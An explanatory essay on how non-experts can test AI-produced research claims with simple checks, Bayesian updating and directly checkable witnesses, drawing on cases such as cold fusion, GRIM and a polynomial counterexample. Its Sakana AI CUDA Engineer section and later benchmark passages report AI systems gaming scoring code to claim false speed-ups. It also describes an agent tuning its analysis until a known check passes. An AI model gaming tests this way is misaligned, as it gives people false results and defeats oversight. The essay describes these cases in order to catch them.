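# How outsiders can test AI-produced research claims with simple checks and predictions

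## What can an outsider check, and what does a passed check show?

A sanity check is a quick test that a correct claim should pass and some false claims will fail. For example, a shopper might round the prices in a basket to see whether the total at the till is plausible, and an engineer might check that both sides of an equation have the same units. Researchers use such tests on their own work, but people who could not have done the work themselves can use many of them too. They have more reason to do so now that AI systems produce research faster than specialists can review it, often in a form that the people responsible for it cannot follow.

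Suppose a water company wants to know why its pipes burst and gives the question to a research agent, an AI system that plans, runs and writes up research with little human help. The agent returns a forty-page report and a formula that scores every pipe by its age, the acidity of the soil around it and the swings in ground temperature. Its main claim is that the highest-scoring 10% of pipes will account for 60% of next winter's bursts. The manager who has to decide whether to dig up those pipes knows the network well but has no training in the statistics behind the formula. The manager is an outsider to this claim, meaning someone who must judge it but cannot follow the reasoning or methods behind it. Whether someone is an outsider depends on the claim, so a statistician who could follow the formula might still be an outsider to an argument about how iron corrodes.

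### Checking the result without the reasoning

Checking the reasoning in the forty pages would mean going through the derivation and asking whether the model suits the data, or whether the agent handled missing records properly. An outsider by definition cannot do this. Checking the result means setting the derivation aside and testing its conclusion.

*Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, a computer science article in Communications of the ACM, starts from the way children learn to check subtraction. To check that a minus b is c, they add c to b and see whether they get a. The addition can confirm the answer without showing how the pupil did the subtraction. The article's fuller example is a program that sorts a list of numbers. Its output is correct if the numbers are in order and are the same ones that went in. Anyone can confirm the order by reading down the list. Confirming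 that no number is missing takes about as much work as sorting, unless the program also outputs a note of where each number stood in the original list. Then a checker only has to look up each position and make sure that none appears twice. The sorting program may be long, intricate and full of mistakes, but the checker is short enough for people to verify completely. The same checker works for every sorting program, because it depends only on what sorting means. An object like that note, which anyone can test directly to confirm a claim, is called a witness.

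Few research claims can be checked as directly as sorting, which has an exact definition of success that a machine can apply today. The claim about the pipes concerns next winter, so no note from the agent could settle it now. An outsider can usually test a consequence of the claim, something that will be true if the claim is true and may well be false if the claim is false. Some of these tests are very simple. *Do a sanity check on your experiments* (Reiter, 2025) advises researchers to read some of their data, system output and evaluation output, looking for anything strange. In Reiter's judgement, an hour or two of this finds many, but not all, of the faults, and it can save weeks or months of work on a broken experiment. The manager could do part of this without any statistics, by reading fifty rows of the table of pipes and noticing that several have burst dates earlier than their installation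 dates.

An outsider needs some care to see which claim a good result supports. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, gives the example of a mechanic who replaces the brake pads on a car. If the new pads work well, the customer has evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but no good evidence that the old ones needed replacing. The manager could make the same mistake by replacing all the listed pipes, seeing no bursts on those streets the next winter and concluding that the formula was right. New pipes seldom burst on any street, so the manager would have to leave some of the listed pipes in the ground to learn anything about the formula.

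### The novice and the eclipse

Philosophers have mostly treated the outsider's problem as one of deciding whom to believe. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice with no reliable opinions in a field can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. John Hardwig had claimed that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, and Goldman examines how far this is true. He considers five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, the verdict of people who assess experts (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and the experts' past records.

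Several of these are of little help to the manager. An expert's argument consists largely of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, specialist claims whose truth a novice cannot judge. The novice usually cannot judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion either. Quick, smooth replies to an opponent may be an indirect sign of mastery, but Goldman warns that a well-coached speaker can give the same impression. A research agent can likewise write fluent prose about an unsound analysis. Another expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert was more likely to agree with a true claim than with a false one. Goldman's extreme case is a guru with slavish followers, where the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. If the manager asks a second copy of the same AI system whether the first was right, its agreement could add little for much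 the same reason.

Exoteric statements are the ones whose truth a novice can judge. The most useful point in Goldman's paper is that an esoteric statement can become exoteric, because its status depends on what the person judging it is in a position to know. For example, an ordinary person in the year 2000 could only guess whether there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. On that day, anyone in the street in Santa Fe will be able to judge the same statement by looking up, without learning any astronomy. If a novice then finds out that somebody predicted the eclipse a century earlier and was right about many others too, the novice can infer that this person had some way of knowing, without having any idea what it was.

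A single right answer to a yes-or-no question could easily be a lucky guess. But Goldman argues that many expert questions have an enormous number of possible answers, so luck is a poor explanation for getting them right. A doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a craft on the moon had to find a working series of steps among indefinitely many that would have failed.

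In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen objects that a forecast of rain tomorrow is not esoteric when it is made, only impossible to verify yet. The difference hardly matters to an outsider, who has to wait and look either way. More importantly, Nguyen distinguishes "obvious" fields from "subtle" ones. Obvious fields produce results that non-experts can judge, such as a car that starts again after a repair. Number theory is subtle because an untrained reader, as Nguyen admits to being, cannot tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage. A subtle field may still be linked to an obvious one. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, for example, and anyone can see that reactors work. A field with neither a test that novices can read nor such a link is a cognitive island, where novices cannot judge an expert's record. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the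 most likely examples.

That division is too coarse for an outsider, because one field can contain both sorts of claim. An outsider may be unable to check a theorem about all prime numbers. But if a paper claims that a particular forty-digit number is not prime and gives two factors, the outsider can confirm the claim by multiplying them.

Levy doubts that novices can get far with any of Goldman's kinds of evidence, because using them well already takes knowledge of the field, for example to tell which past successes are relevant to the question at hand. In long public disputes, the two sides disagree about the record itself, and if the record is clear to everyone, the dispute has usually ended already. This is a strong argument about some of Levy's own cases, such as climate change and pandemic lockdowns. It has less force against a result that a research agent has just finished, because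 nobody has had time to run the easy checks. Part of the objection still applies, because somebody has to know what a claim implies before anyone can test the implication. If the manager asks the agent to propose the test, the agent may propose one that the formula would pass even if it didn't work.

Goldman's novice uses past success to decide whom to trust and then takes the new claim on trust, while an outsider with a sanity check tests the new claim itself. The two methods can be combined. An agent's record gives some idea of how probable its claim was before the check, and the result of the check should then raise or lower that probability.

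### How far one check should move an outsider

The size of the move depends on two rates. The false-pass rate is the share of false claims that pass a given check, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that fail it. Suppose that 95% of true claims pass some check, which makes the false-alarm rate 5%, and that 25% of false claims pass it too. Suppose also that one in five claims like the one about the pipes turns out to be true. These are made-up figures, but the method is the same for real ones. In a batch of 1,000 such claims the check would give these results:

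| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| False claims | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| All claims | 390 | 610 | 1,000 |

About 49% of the claims that pass are true (190 of 390), compared with about 2% of those that fail (10 of 610). A pass should therefore raise the manager's confidence in a claim from 20% to 49%, but the claim is still slightly more likely to be false than true.

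Bayes' rule gives the same answers without the head count. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.20/0.80, or 1 to 4. The rule, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule, amounts to this:

odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

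The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the check's result is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a pass, the ratio is 0.95/0.25, or 3.8. Multiplying the starting odds of 1/4 by 3.8 gives odds of 0.95. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the claim now has a probability of 0.95/1.95, or 49%. For a failure, the ratio is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15, so the odds fall from 1/4 to 1/60, which is a probability of 1 in 61.

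The starting figure matters a good deal. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a medical example with the same starting odds, one sick patient for every four healthy ones. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. It raises the odds of sickness to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. A patient who tests positive is still more likely to be healthy than sick, even though the test detects 90% of cases.

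People who disagree about the starting figure can still agree about the likelihood ratio. If they do, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, any disagreement about what the evidence shows comes entirely from what they believed beforehand. The check with rates of 5% and 25% would change five people's estimates as follows.

| Confidence before | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
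| 5% | 17% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 49% | 2% |
| 50% | 79% | 6% |
| 80% | 94% | 21% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 87% |

### Why a failure usually says more than a pass

In this example, a pass multiplies the odds by 3.8, while a failure divides them by 15. The pass moves the manager's estimate by more percentage points, but only because a claim that starts at 20% has little room to fall. *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing* (Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues, 2019) gives a rough scale for medical tests. A positive result is strong evidence that the patient has the condition if its likelihood ratio is above 10, moderate evidence if it is between 5 and 10, and weak evidence if it is between 2 and 5. A negative result is strong evidence that the condition is absent if its ratio is below 0.1, moderate evidence if it is between 0.1 and 0.2, and weak evidence if it is between 0.2 and 0.5. By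 that standard, the manager's pass would be weak evidence for the formula, and a failure, at about 0.07, would be strong evidence against it.

The imbalance arises because people design sanity checks around something that must hold if the claim is true. For instance, the shares of a whole must add up to 100%. A true claim fails such a check only through some accident in the reporting or the checking, so the false-alarm rate is close to zero. But a claim can be false in many ways that leave the shares adding up to 100%, so the false-pass rate may be high. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra making the same point about software, that testing can show a program has bugs but never that it has none.

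A little algebra gives the exact condition. Write a for the false-alarm rate and f for the false-pass rate. A pass multiplies the odds by (1 − a)/f, and a failure divides them by (1 − f)/a. The failure has the larger effect when

(1 − f)/a > (1 − a)/f

which rearranges to

(f − a)(1 − a − f) > 0

If true claims pass a check more often than false ones do, the bracket 1 − a − f is positive. A failure then outweighs a pass exactly when true claims fail less often than false claims pass (a < f).

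Some good checks do not meet that condition. If the manager tries the formula on one small village with only a handful of bursts, chance strongly affects the result. Perhaps half of all true claims would fail the trial, and only 5% of false ones would pass it. A pass then multiplies the odds by 10 and raises the probability that a claim is true from 20% to 71%, whereas a failure roughly halves the odds and lowers the probability to 12%. A manager who dropped every claim that failed such a trial would discard half of the true ones. Witnesses are another exception. Hardly any false claim passes when someone multiplies two proposed factors to check it, so a pass is close to proof. A correct forecast of the day and town of an eclipse is nearly as strong, because very few wrong theories would predict the same day and town.

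Even where the condition does hold, a failed check doesn't always show that a claim is false. The bottom row of the table shows a claim that still has an 87% chance of being true after failing a fairly good check, because it started at 99%. Medical students learn that a negative result on a sensitive test rules the disease out, and Baeyens and colleagues show how this rule can mislead. Their figures include a test that detects 80% of cases and correctly clears 40% of healthy people. If 80% of the patients have the disease, two out of three negative results are wrong. A check can also fail because of a mistake in the write-up that doesn't affect the finding. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* explains that when a program's note about its own result is invalid, either the program went wrong or the programmer made a mistake in producing the note. The article treats the second case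 as serious too, because it suggests that the programmer does not fully understand the program.

A check can look sensible yet provide almost no information, whether it is passed or failed. Clinicians use the O'Brien test to look for a particular shoulder injury. In the pooled results that Baeyens and colleagues cite, 66% of people with the injury test positive, as do 64% of people without it, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 1.03.

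The two rates also depend on which claims reach the check. Baeyens and colleagues warn that shoulder tests look more accurate than they are when surgeons try them on patients who have already been screened. A research agent might run the manager's check before handing over its report and rework the analysis until it passes. Every false claim that reaches the manager will then pass, just as the true ones do, so the likelihood ratio of a pass drops to 1 and the manager learns nothing from it. This is a reason to prefer checks that rely on information the agent could not see while it worked.

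### Five kinds of check

The manager can choose from five kinds of check, which differ in how often they let a false claim through. Passing several of them proves less than it seems to if the same mistake can get past them all.

- The manager can ask whether the reported numbers are possible, for instance whether the pipes in the agent's tables add up to the number of pipes in the network.
- Some claims allow a direct calculation: if the agent says that one crew could replace every listed pipe before November and attaches a timetable, the timetable is a witness, and anyone can add up the hours.
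- A pre-registered prediction is one that somebody records unalterably before anyone involved could know the result, as when the manager lodges the list of pipes with a notary in October and counts the bursts in spring.
- Held-out data are data that the company keeps from the agent and uses only to test the finished result, such as the repair records of one whole district.
- A cheap experiment may contradict the claim, and one of the cheapest is a null control, in which the manager has someone shuffle the burst records at random among the pipes and rerun the whole analysis, which should now find nothing.

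## Are the reported numbers possible?

Some research claims contain a number that cannot be right, whatever method produced it. An outsider can find many of these with multiplication, division and one known limit. An order-of-magnitude check compares a figure with a rough estimate of how large it could be, and ignores any gap smaller than about tenfold. A conservation check compares the amount going in with the amount coming out, for a quantity that cannot come from nowhere, such as energy or water. A consistency check compares the reported figures with one another.

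The manager of the water company could try all three on the report about the pipes. If the agent puts the average repair at £400,000, and the manager knows that four people usually finish one in a day, the figure probably has a misplaced decimal point. If the agent claims that bursts lose 30 million litres a day, the manager can look up how much water the company pumps into the network (say 100 million litres) and how much reaches customers' meters (say 85 million). Only 15 million litres are missing, so bursts can't be losing 30 million.

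Checking whether the reported numbers agree with each other takes slightly more work. The agent claims that the top tenth of pipes account for 60% of bursts. Those pipes would then burst at 6 times the average rate and the others at 0.44 times (40% of the bursts spread over 90% of the pipes), a ratio of 13.5. If a table elsewhere in the report gives a ratio of 4, at least one of the two figures is wrong, because at that ratio the top tenth would account for only 31% of the bursts.

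### How fast could a program run?

Computer hardware has limits that anyone can look up. A processor has to fetch data from memory before it can work on them, and manufacturers publish the top speed of the memory. Suppose a research agent claims to have written a program that processes 4 GB of data in half a millisecond, on a machine whose memory runs at 2 TB per second. Moving the data alone takes

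4 GB ÷ 2,000 GB per second = 0.002 seconds, or 2 milliseconds

so the program can't have finished in half a millisecond if it did all the work. An outsider can reach this conclusion without reading a line of the program.

Arithmetic takes time as well. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a widely used set of tasks for testing AI-written programs, works through an example for Nvidia's H100 chip. The program multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers), each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Each entry in the answer takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of 137 billion operations. The chip must also read the two matrices and write a third, at two bytes per number.

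| | Work | Top speed of the chip | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 137 billion operations | 990 trillion per second | 0.138 ms |
| Moving data | 96 MB | 3.35 TB per second | 0.029 ms |

The chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so the shortest possible running time is the longer of the two times, 0.138 milliseconds. If a program appears to run faster than that, the lab concludes that "something is wrong". This limit assumes that the chip never idles, so the lab suggests a closer look even at a program that only just reaches it.

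This assumes that the program must do all the work, but sometimes it can legitimately skip most of it. If one of the matrices is diagonal, meaning that every entry off its main diagonal is zero, each entry in the answer takes a single multiplication. The program then doesn't need the 137 billion operations, and the limit is much lower. An outsider who finds a time that seems impossible should therefore ask what work the program skipped and whether that work was necessary.

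### The AI CUDA Engineer

On February 20, 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write faster GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out AI calculations on graphics chips. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quotes the company's claim of speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard software library for building AI. The typical gain was much smaller. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported that their system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those 186. A few tasks showed far larger gains, including 57 times for multiplication by a diagonal matrix and 112 times for a task that combined a three-dimensional convolution with two further steps.

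Neither of these ratios is impossible, because the baseline program may be very slow. That could well be true for the diagonal matrix, since a general multiplication routine spends nearly all its time multiplying by zero. To apply the hardware limit, an outsider needs the running time in milliseconds and the amount of work. A ratio of 112 is still a good reason to ask for both figures, because specialists have tuned PyTorch for years and are unlikely to have missed speedups of that size on many common operations.

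Sakana had published its programs along with the paper, so outsiders could run them. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports that these outsiders failed to confirm the speed-ups. A Twitter user called @main_horse helped to find the reason, which was that the system had found a flaw in the scoring code that in some cases let it avoid the test for correct answers. Lange and colleagues write that they checked their best programs for accuracy over a range of inputs, but this evidently was not enough.

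By February 24 the company had apologised, tightened its tests and promised to revise the paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, expected the real gain to be closer to 10% to 100%, or 1.1 to 2 times, according to a Nikkei Asia story in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. The task with the 112-fold gain was also flawed, because its correct answer is zero for every input and a program could be right without doing any of the work. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later excluded it for this reason.

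Seven months after the announcement, a team from Sakana published a follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The team ran its newer system on 200 of the tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 when they left out the tasks with loopholes, some of which had allowed false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Few people would have questioned an average of 3.13, but a hundred programs would average about 3.1 if ninety-nine of them ran 1.5 times as fast as before and a faulty test gave a false speed-up of 165 times for the last. An outsider should therefore ask for the largest individual results as well as the average.

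AI agents still produce such figures. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes early runs in which the reported speed-up sometimes exceeded 1,000 times because of a weakness in the testing software. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), from Nvidia, builds the hardware limit into the score by calculating the shortest possible time for each of 235 tasks. A program scores 0.5 if it matches a reference program and 1 if it reaches the limit, so even someone who doesn't know the task can see that a score above 1 needs explaining. The team's own agent reached a median of 0.732, and 14.5% of its submissions were flagged for gaming the test.

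### Cold fusion and the missing neutrons

In March 1989, the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had used a palladium electrode to pass a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron. They reported more heat than the electricity could account for, and attributed the excess to deuterium nuclei fusing inside the palladium.

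Physicists already knew what deuterium fusion produces. About half the time, two nuclei form helium-3 and a free neutron and release 3.3 MeV of energy. The rest of the time they form tritium and a proton and release 4.0 MeV. (One MeV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules.) An average fusion therefore releases about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. A watt is one joule per second, so one watt of heat requires

1 ÷ (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² fusions per second

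and half of these yield a neutron. That makes roughly a trillion neutrons per second for every watt.

The heat that Fleischmann and Pons reported implied about 10¹³ neutrons per second from each cubic centimetre. They reported about 10⁴, a billion times too few. At a meeting in Los Angeles that spring, they said they no longer had confidence even in that measurement. An outsider could have been suspicious without neutron counts, because the people running the experiment were in good health. A trillion neutrons per second would give anyone standing a metre from the unshielded apparatus a fatal dose of radiation within an hour.

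The calculation rules out ordinary deuterium fusion as the source of the heat, but it can't show that there was no heat. Defenders of the experiment still say the heat was real, but no longer attribute it to ordinary fusion. Scientific American's *It's Not Cold Fusion... But It's Something*, an opinion piece, accepts that the products looked nothing like those of deuterium fusion and presents the results as a chance to explore something new in chemistry and physics. Supporters also cite later experiments. According to *Does cold fusion exist*, researchers have since produced the effect by loading palladium with deuterium in many other ways, often with a higher success rate than the original method.

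Proposing a new reaction gets the claim past the neutron check, but the claim should then start with lower odds than one about a known process, because nobody had independent grounds for believing in such a reaction. The new reaction also has to leave some product in proportion to the heat. If it turns deuterium into ordinary helium, for instance, each reaction releases about 23.8 MeV, and one watt requires some 260 billion helium atoms per second. Researchers can look for that helium, but this is much harder than looking for neutrons, because a day's output would be less than a thousandth of a millilitre of gas and air already contains helium. If a defender names no product, outsiders can check only the heat measurement.

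### Averages that no data could produce

Nick Brown and James Heathers devised GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means), a consistency check for published averages. Suppose 28 people answer a question in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and a paper reports a mean of 5.19. The answers must add up to a whole number. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, so the nearest possible totals are 145 and 146. But 145/28 rounds to 5.18 and 146/28 rounds to 5.21, so no set of 28 whole-number answers has a mean of 5.19.

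In *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers collected 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals and could test 71 of them. Of those, 36 contained at least one apparently impossible mean, and 16 contained several. Brown and Heathers asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received it for nine, all of which had at least one reporting error. The researchers who refused may have had better or worse data than those who agreed, so the nine cases don't give an error rate for the rest, but they show that the test was finding real mistakes.

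With 28 answers, a random slip in the decimals will pass the test 28% of the time, because the possible means are 1/28 apart and only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur. With 50 answers, half of such slips will pass. With 100 or more, every mean to two decimal places is possible, so the test is useless. Averaging several questions into one score can have the same effect, since 28 people answering four questions each give 112 answers.

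GRIM also works outside psychology, wherever researchers average whole numbers, such as symptom counts or tallies of errors (Octym, 2026). It works on percentages too, because they are averages of ones and zeros. If the water company's agent reports that 17% of nine cast-iron mains burst last winter, the manager can see that the figure is impossible, because one main would be 11% and two would be 22%. An agent that computes its averages with code should rarely fail this test, whereas one that fills in a plausible figure while writing would often fail it in a small sample. Checking a long report by hand is tedious, but a script by Pleunes, from a thesis at Leiden University, uses AI to extract the figures for the test.

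True findings can also fail GRIM. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) stresses that the test only works if the answers are whole numbers and the tester knows how many there were. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, a mean of 5.19 becomes possible, because 140/27 is 5.185. Rounding can also cause problems, since 209/40 is exactly 5.225, which some software prints as 5.22 and some as 5.23. An impossible mean is weak evidence of fraud on its own, so the sensible response is to ask the researchers how many people answered, and to ask for the data if they can't explain the failure.

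### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

Sometimes the limit is wrong and the claim is right. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated how long the Earth could have been cooling. The ground gets warmer with depth, as miners knew. Kelvin treated the Earth as a solid body that had started out hot throughout and had lost heat only by conduction, the way heat travels along a metal spoon. In such a body the rise in temperature near the surface becomes gentler over time, so its present steepness gives the age:

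age = T² ÷ (π × κ × G²)

Here T is the starting temperature, G is the rise in temperature per foot of depth, and κ measures how readily heat spreads through rock. Kelvin used 7,000°F for T, 1°F per 50 feet for G and 400 square feet per year for κ, which gives about 97 million years. These figures were uncertain, so he allowed a range of 24 million to 400 million years, according to *Kelvin, Perry and the age of the earth*. Geologists thought that erosion and the build-up of sediment had needed far longer, and they were right. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, eleven times the top of Kelvin's range.

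The range allowed for errors in the three numbers but not in the assumption about how heat moves. John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, saw that if the Earth's interior can flow, it keeps carrying heat up to the base of a thin crust, so the temperature near the surface keeps rising steeply with depth for much longer. Perry guessed that a solid layer 30 miles thick lay over a well-mixed interior and, as Lienhard recounts, arrived at an age of two or three billion years. Kelvin replied, in a passage reprinted in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, that there was no ground for assuming that hot rock conducts heat better than cool rock. That answered one of Perry's suggestions but did not rule out a flowing interior.

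Stevenson (2010), in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, argues that Kelvin went wrong more by ignoring every means of heat transfer except conduction than by leaving out radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within and was not yet known. Many people blame the missing radioactive heat, but even an Earth without it would very likely have a slowly churning interior.

An outsider in the 1860s could have followed Kelvin's arithmetic and concluded that the geologists' claim about the Earth's age had failed a basic check. One way to avoid this mistake is to write down what a limit assumes and ask whether anyone has tested the assumption in the relevant conditions. Engineers can measure the speed of a memory chip, and physicists have tested the conservation of energy in many experiments. They had also tested the speed-of-light limit many times before the 2011 claim that neutrinos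 had exceeded it. But Kelvin's calculation depended on how heat moved deep inside the Earth, which nobody had observed. If there is a 10% chance that a limit is wrong, as many as 10% of true claims might break it. A failure can then divide the odds that a claim is true by no more than ten, however exact the calculation.

### Possible numbers that are false

This kind of arithmetic can catch unit and decimal errors, miscopied figures, measurements that left out part of the work, and carelessly invented data, but only when the error pushes a number past a limit or makes it inconsistent with another number. It misses smaller errors and possible numbers that come from the wrong experiment.

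Zhang and colleagues asked seven language models to write programs for the KernelBench tasks. Under the standard test, the best model's programs ran on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch, a plausible figure that breaks no limit. The researchers then compared the programs with a faster mode of PyTorch, which users can switch on with one command, and tested the answers on inputs unlike those in the standard test. The average fell to 0.88, slower than PyTorch. The faster mode mattered mostly for the tasks that consist largely of matrix multiplication, about a fifth of the total, while the new inputs exposed programs that worked only on the usual kind of data.

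To find either fault, somebody had to ask what the programs were faster than and whether they still gave right answers when the inputs changed, because no calculation with the figure of 1.43 could have revealed it. An outsider can ask for numbers that have a limit. A running time in milliseconds is easier to check than a speed-up, and a percentage is easier to check when the count behind it is also given. If the agent can't supply these numbers, the outsider learns that nobody can run the check yet.

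## Which claims can be tested by direct calculation?

Checks on reported figures are mostly useful for rejecting claims, because a plausible number can still be wrong. A witness, such as the two factors of a forty-digit number, can confirm a claim. Finding the factors can take a lot of computing, but multiplying them takes a minute. Science News' *Crowdsourcing peer review* compares this to searching for lost keys for hours and then recognising them instantly.

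Claims that come with a witness, an object that anyone can check directly, suit outsiders because the check doesn't depend on who found the witness or how. False claims pass so rarely that a pass may be millions of times more likely, or far more, if the claim is true than if it is false.

### A counterexample in three variables

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant, which can be calculated at every point, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks the space nearby. If the determinant is not zero at a given point, the points very close to that one all land in different places. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then no two points land in the same place, however far apart they start, and a second polynomial map can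 undo the first.

On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's AI model Claude Fable 5. The announcement was a very casual post on X, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote the map out in full in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It turns three numbers x, y and z into these three:

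first: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

second: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

third: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To confirm the counterexample, an outsider has to show that two different points land in the same place and that the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. The first part is school arithmetic. At the point (0, 0, −1/4) nearly every term is zero, and the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, which gives:

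first: −1/8 × 13/2 + 9/4 × 1/4 = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

second: −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

third: 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Both points land on (−1/4, 0, 0), and so does (−1, 3/2, 13/2).

The determinant takes more algebra. It combines nine rates of change, one for each pairing of an output with an input, and everything cancels except −2. Free software can do the algebra in seconds, and *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a short program for it. Someone who doubts the algebra can calculate the determinant at random points instead. Tao estimates that it could be a polynomial of degree as high as 18. If such a polynomial were not always −2, it would equal −2 at no more than 1.8% of points whose coordinates are chosen at random from a thousand values. It would therefore pass a check at three random points less than six times in a million.

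Finding the map was much harder. Every coefficient of the determinant except the constant term must be zero. Tao's post gives the number of these coefficients as 1,299, but its formula gives 1,329; the error doesn't affect the argument. Three general polynomials of the map's degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust, so Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Tao also explains that the map is a disguised form of multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A cubic with three different linear factors has three such factorizations, which is why three points share one result. An outsider can confirm the counterexample without knowing any of this.

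Asking an AI system would have been less reliable than doing the calculation. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the announcement, what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found one.

### The seeds behind a cryptographic standard

A witness can also settle a question about the past. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, equations that computers use to sign messages so that others can verify the sender. Each curve depends on a "seed", a string of 160 binary digits. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected that it had tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a secret weakness. According to the best available story, recounted in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*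 (2026), Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made the seeds by scrambling a joke sentence such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but nobody could remember the sentence.

Claude found that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this with a separately written program. For the most familiar curve, P-256, the recipe is as follows:

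1. Start the generator with 871696354, the number of seconds from the beginning of 1970 to 01:52:34 on August 16, 1997 (UTC).
2. Cut its output into blocks of 20 bytes and try each block as a seed, rejecting those that don't give a valid curve.
3. Compare the 1,842nd block with the published seed, which begins C49D3608. They are identical.

Anyone can test the claim by running the generator from the given starting number and checking that it produces the curve's seed. The generator accepts about 4.3 billion starting numbers. Even if someone had tried them all and checked the first 10,000 blocks of output from each, the chance of matching one particular 160-bit seed by luck would be about 3 in 10³⁵. The same method also produces the seeds of the other four curves in the main set.

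The program yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good reason for the missing ones. The match also doesn't prove directly that the curves are free of a planted weakness, since someone could have chosen the time on purpose. Valsorda responds by counting the choices that person would have had. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and allowing any of the first 16 suitable candidates for each second gives about a billion possible seeds. A method that the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described for planting a weakness relied on some 10²¹ choices. An outsider can check the multiplication but has to rely on cryptographers for the 10²¹ figure.

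### Checking a product with random numbers

A checker can test some answers with little computation, even without a separate witness. Repeating the multiplication of the two 4,096-row matrices in the H100 example to check the answer would take another 137 billion operations. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that needs fewer operations. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C. The checker tosses a coin for each column of C to make a list r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C × r. If C is right, the two results always match.

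Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and a claimed answer C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last entry should be 50. There are four equally likely lists:

| r | B × r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
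| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

The wrong answer passes half the time, and no wrong answer of any size can pass more often. Any wrong answer has at least one entry with a nonzero error d. If the coin for that entry's column is tossed last, the earlier tosses have already fixed the total s from the other errors in its row. The two sides then differ in that row by s if the last coin gives 0 and by s + d if it gives 1. These differences can't both be zero, so at least one result of the last toss exposes the error.

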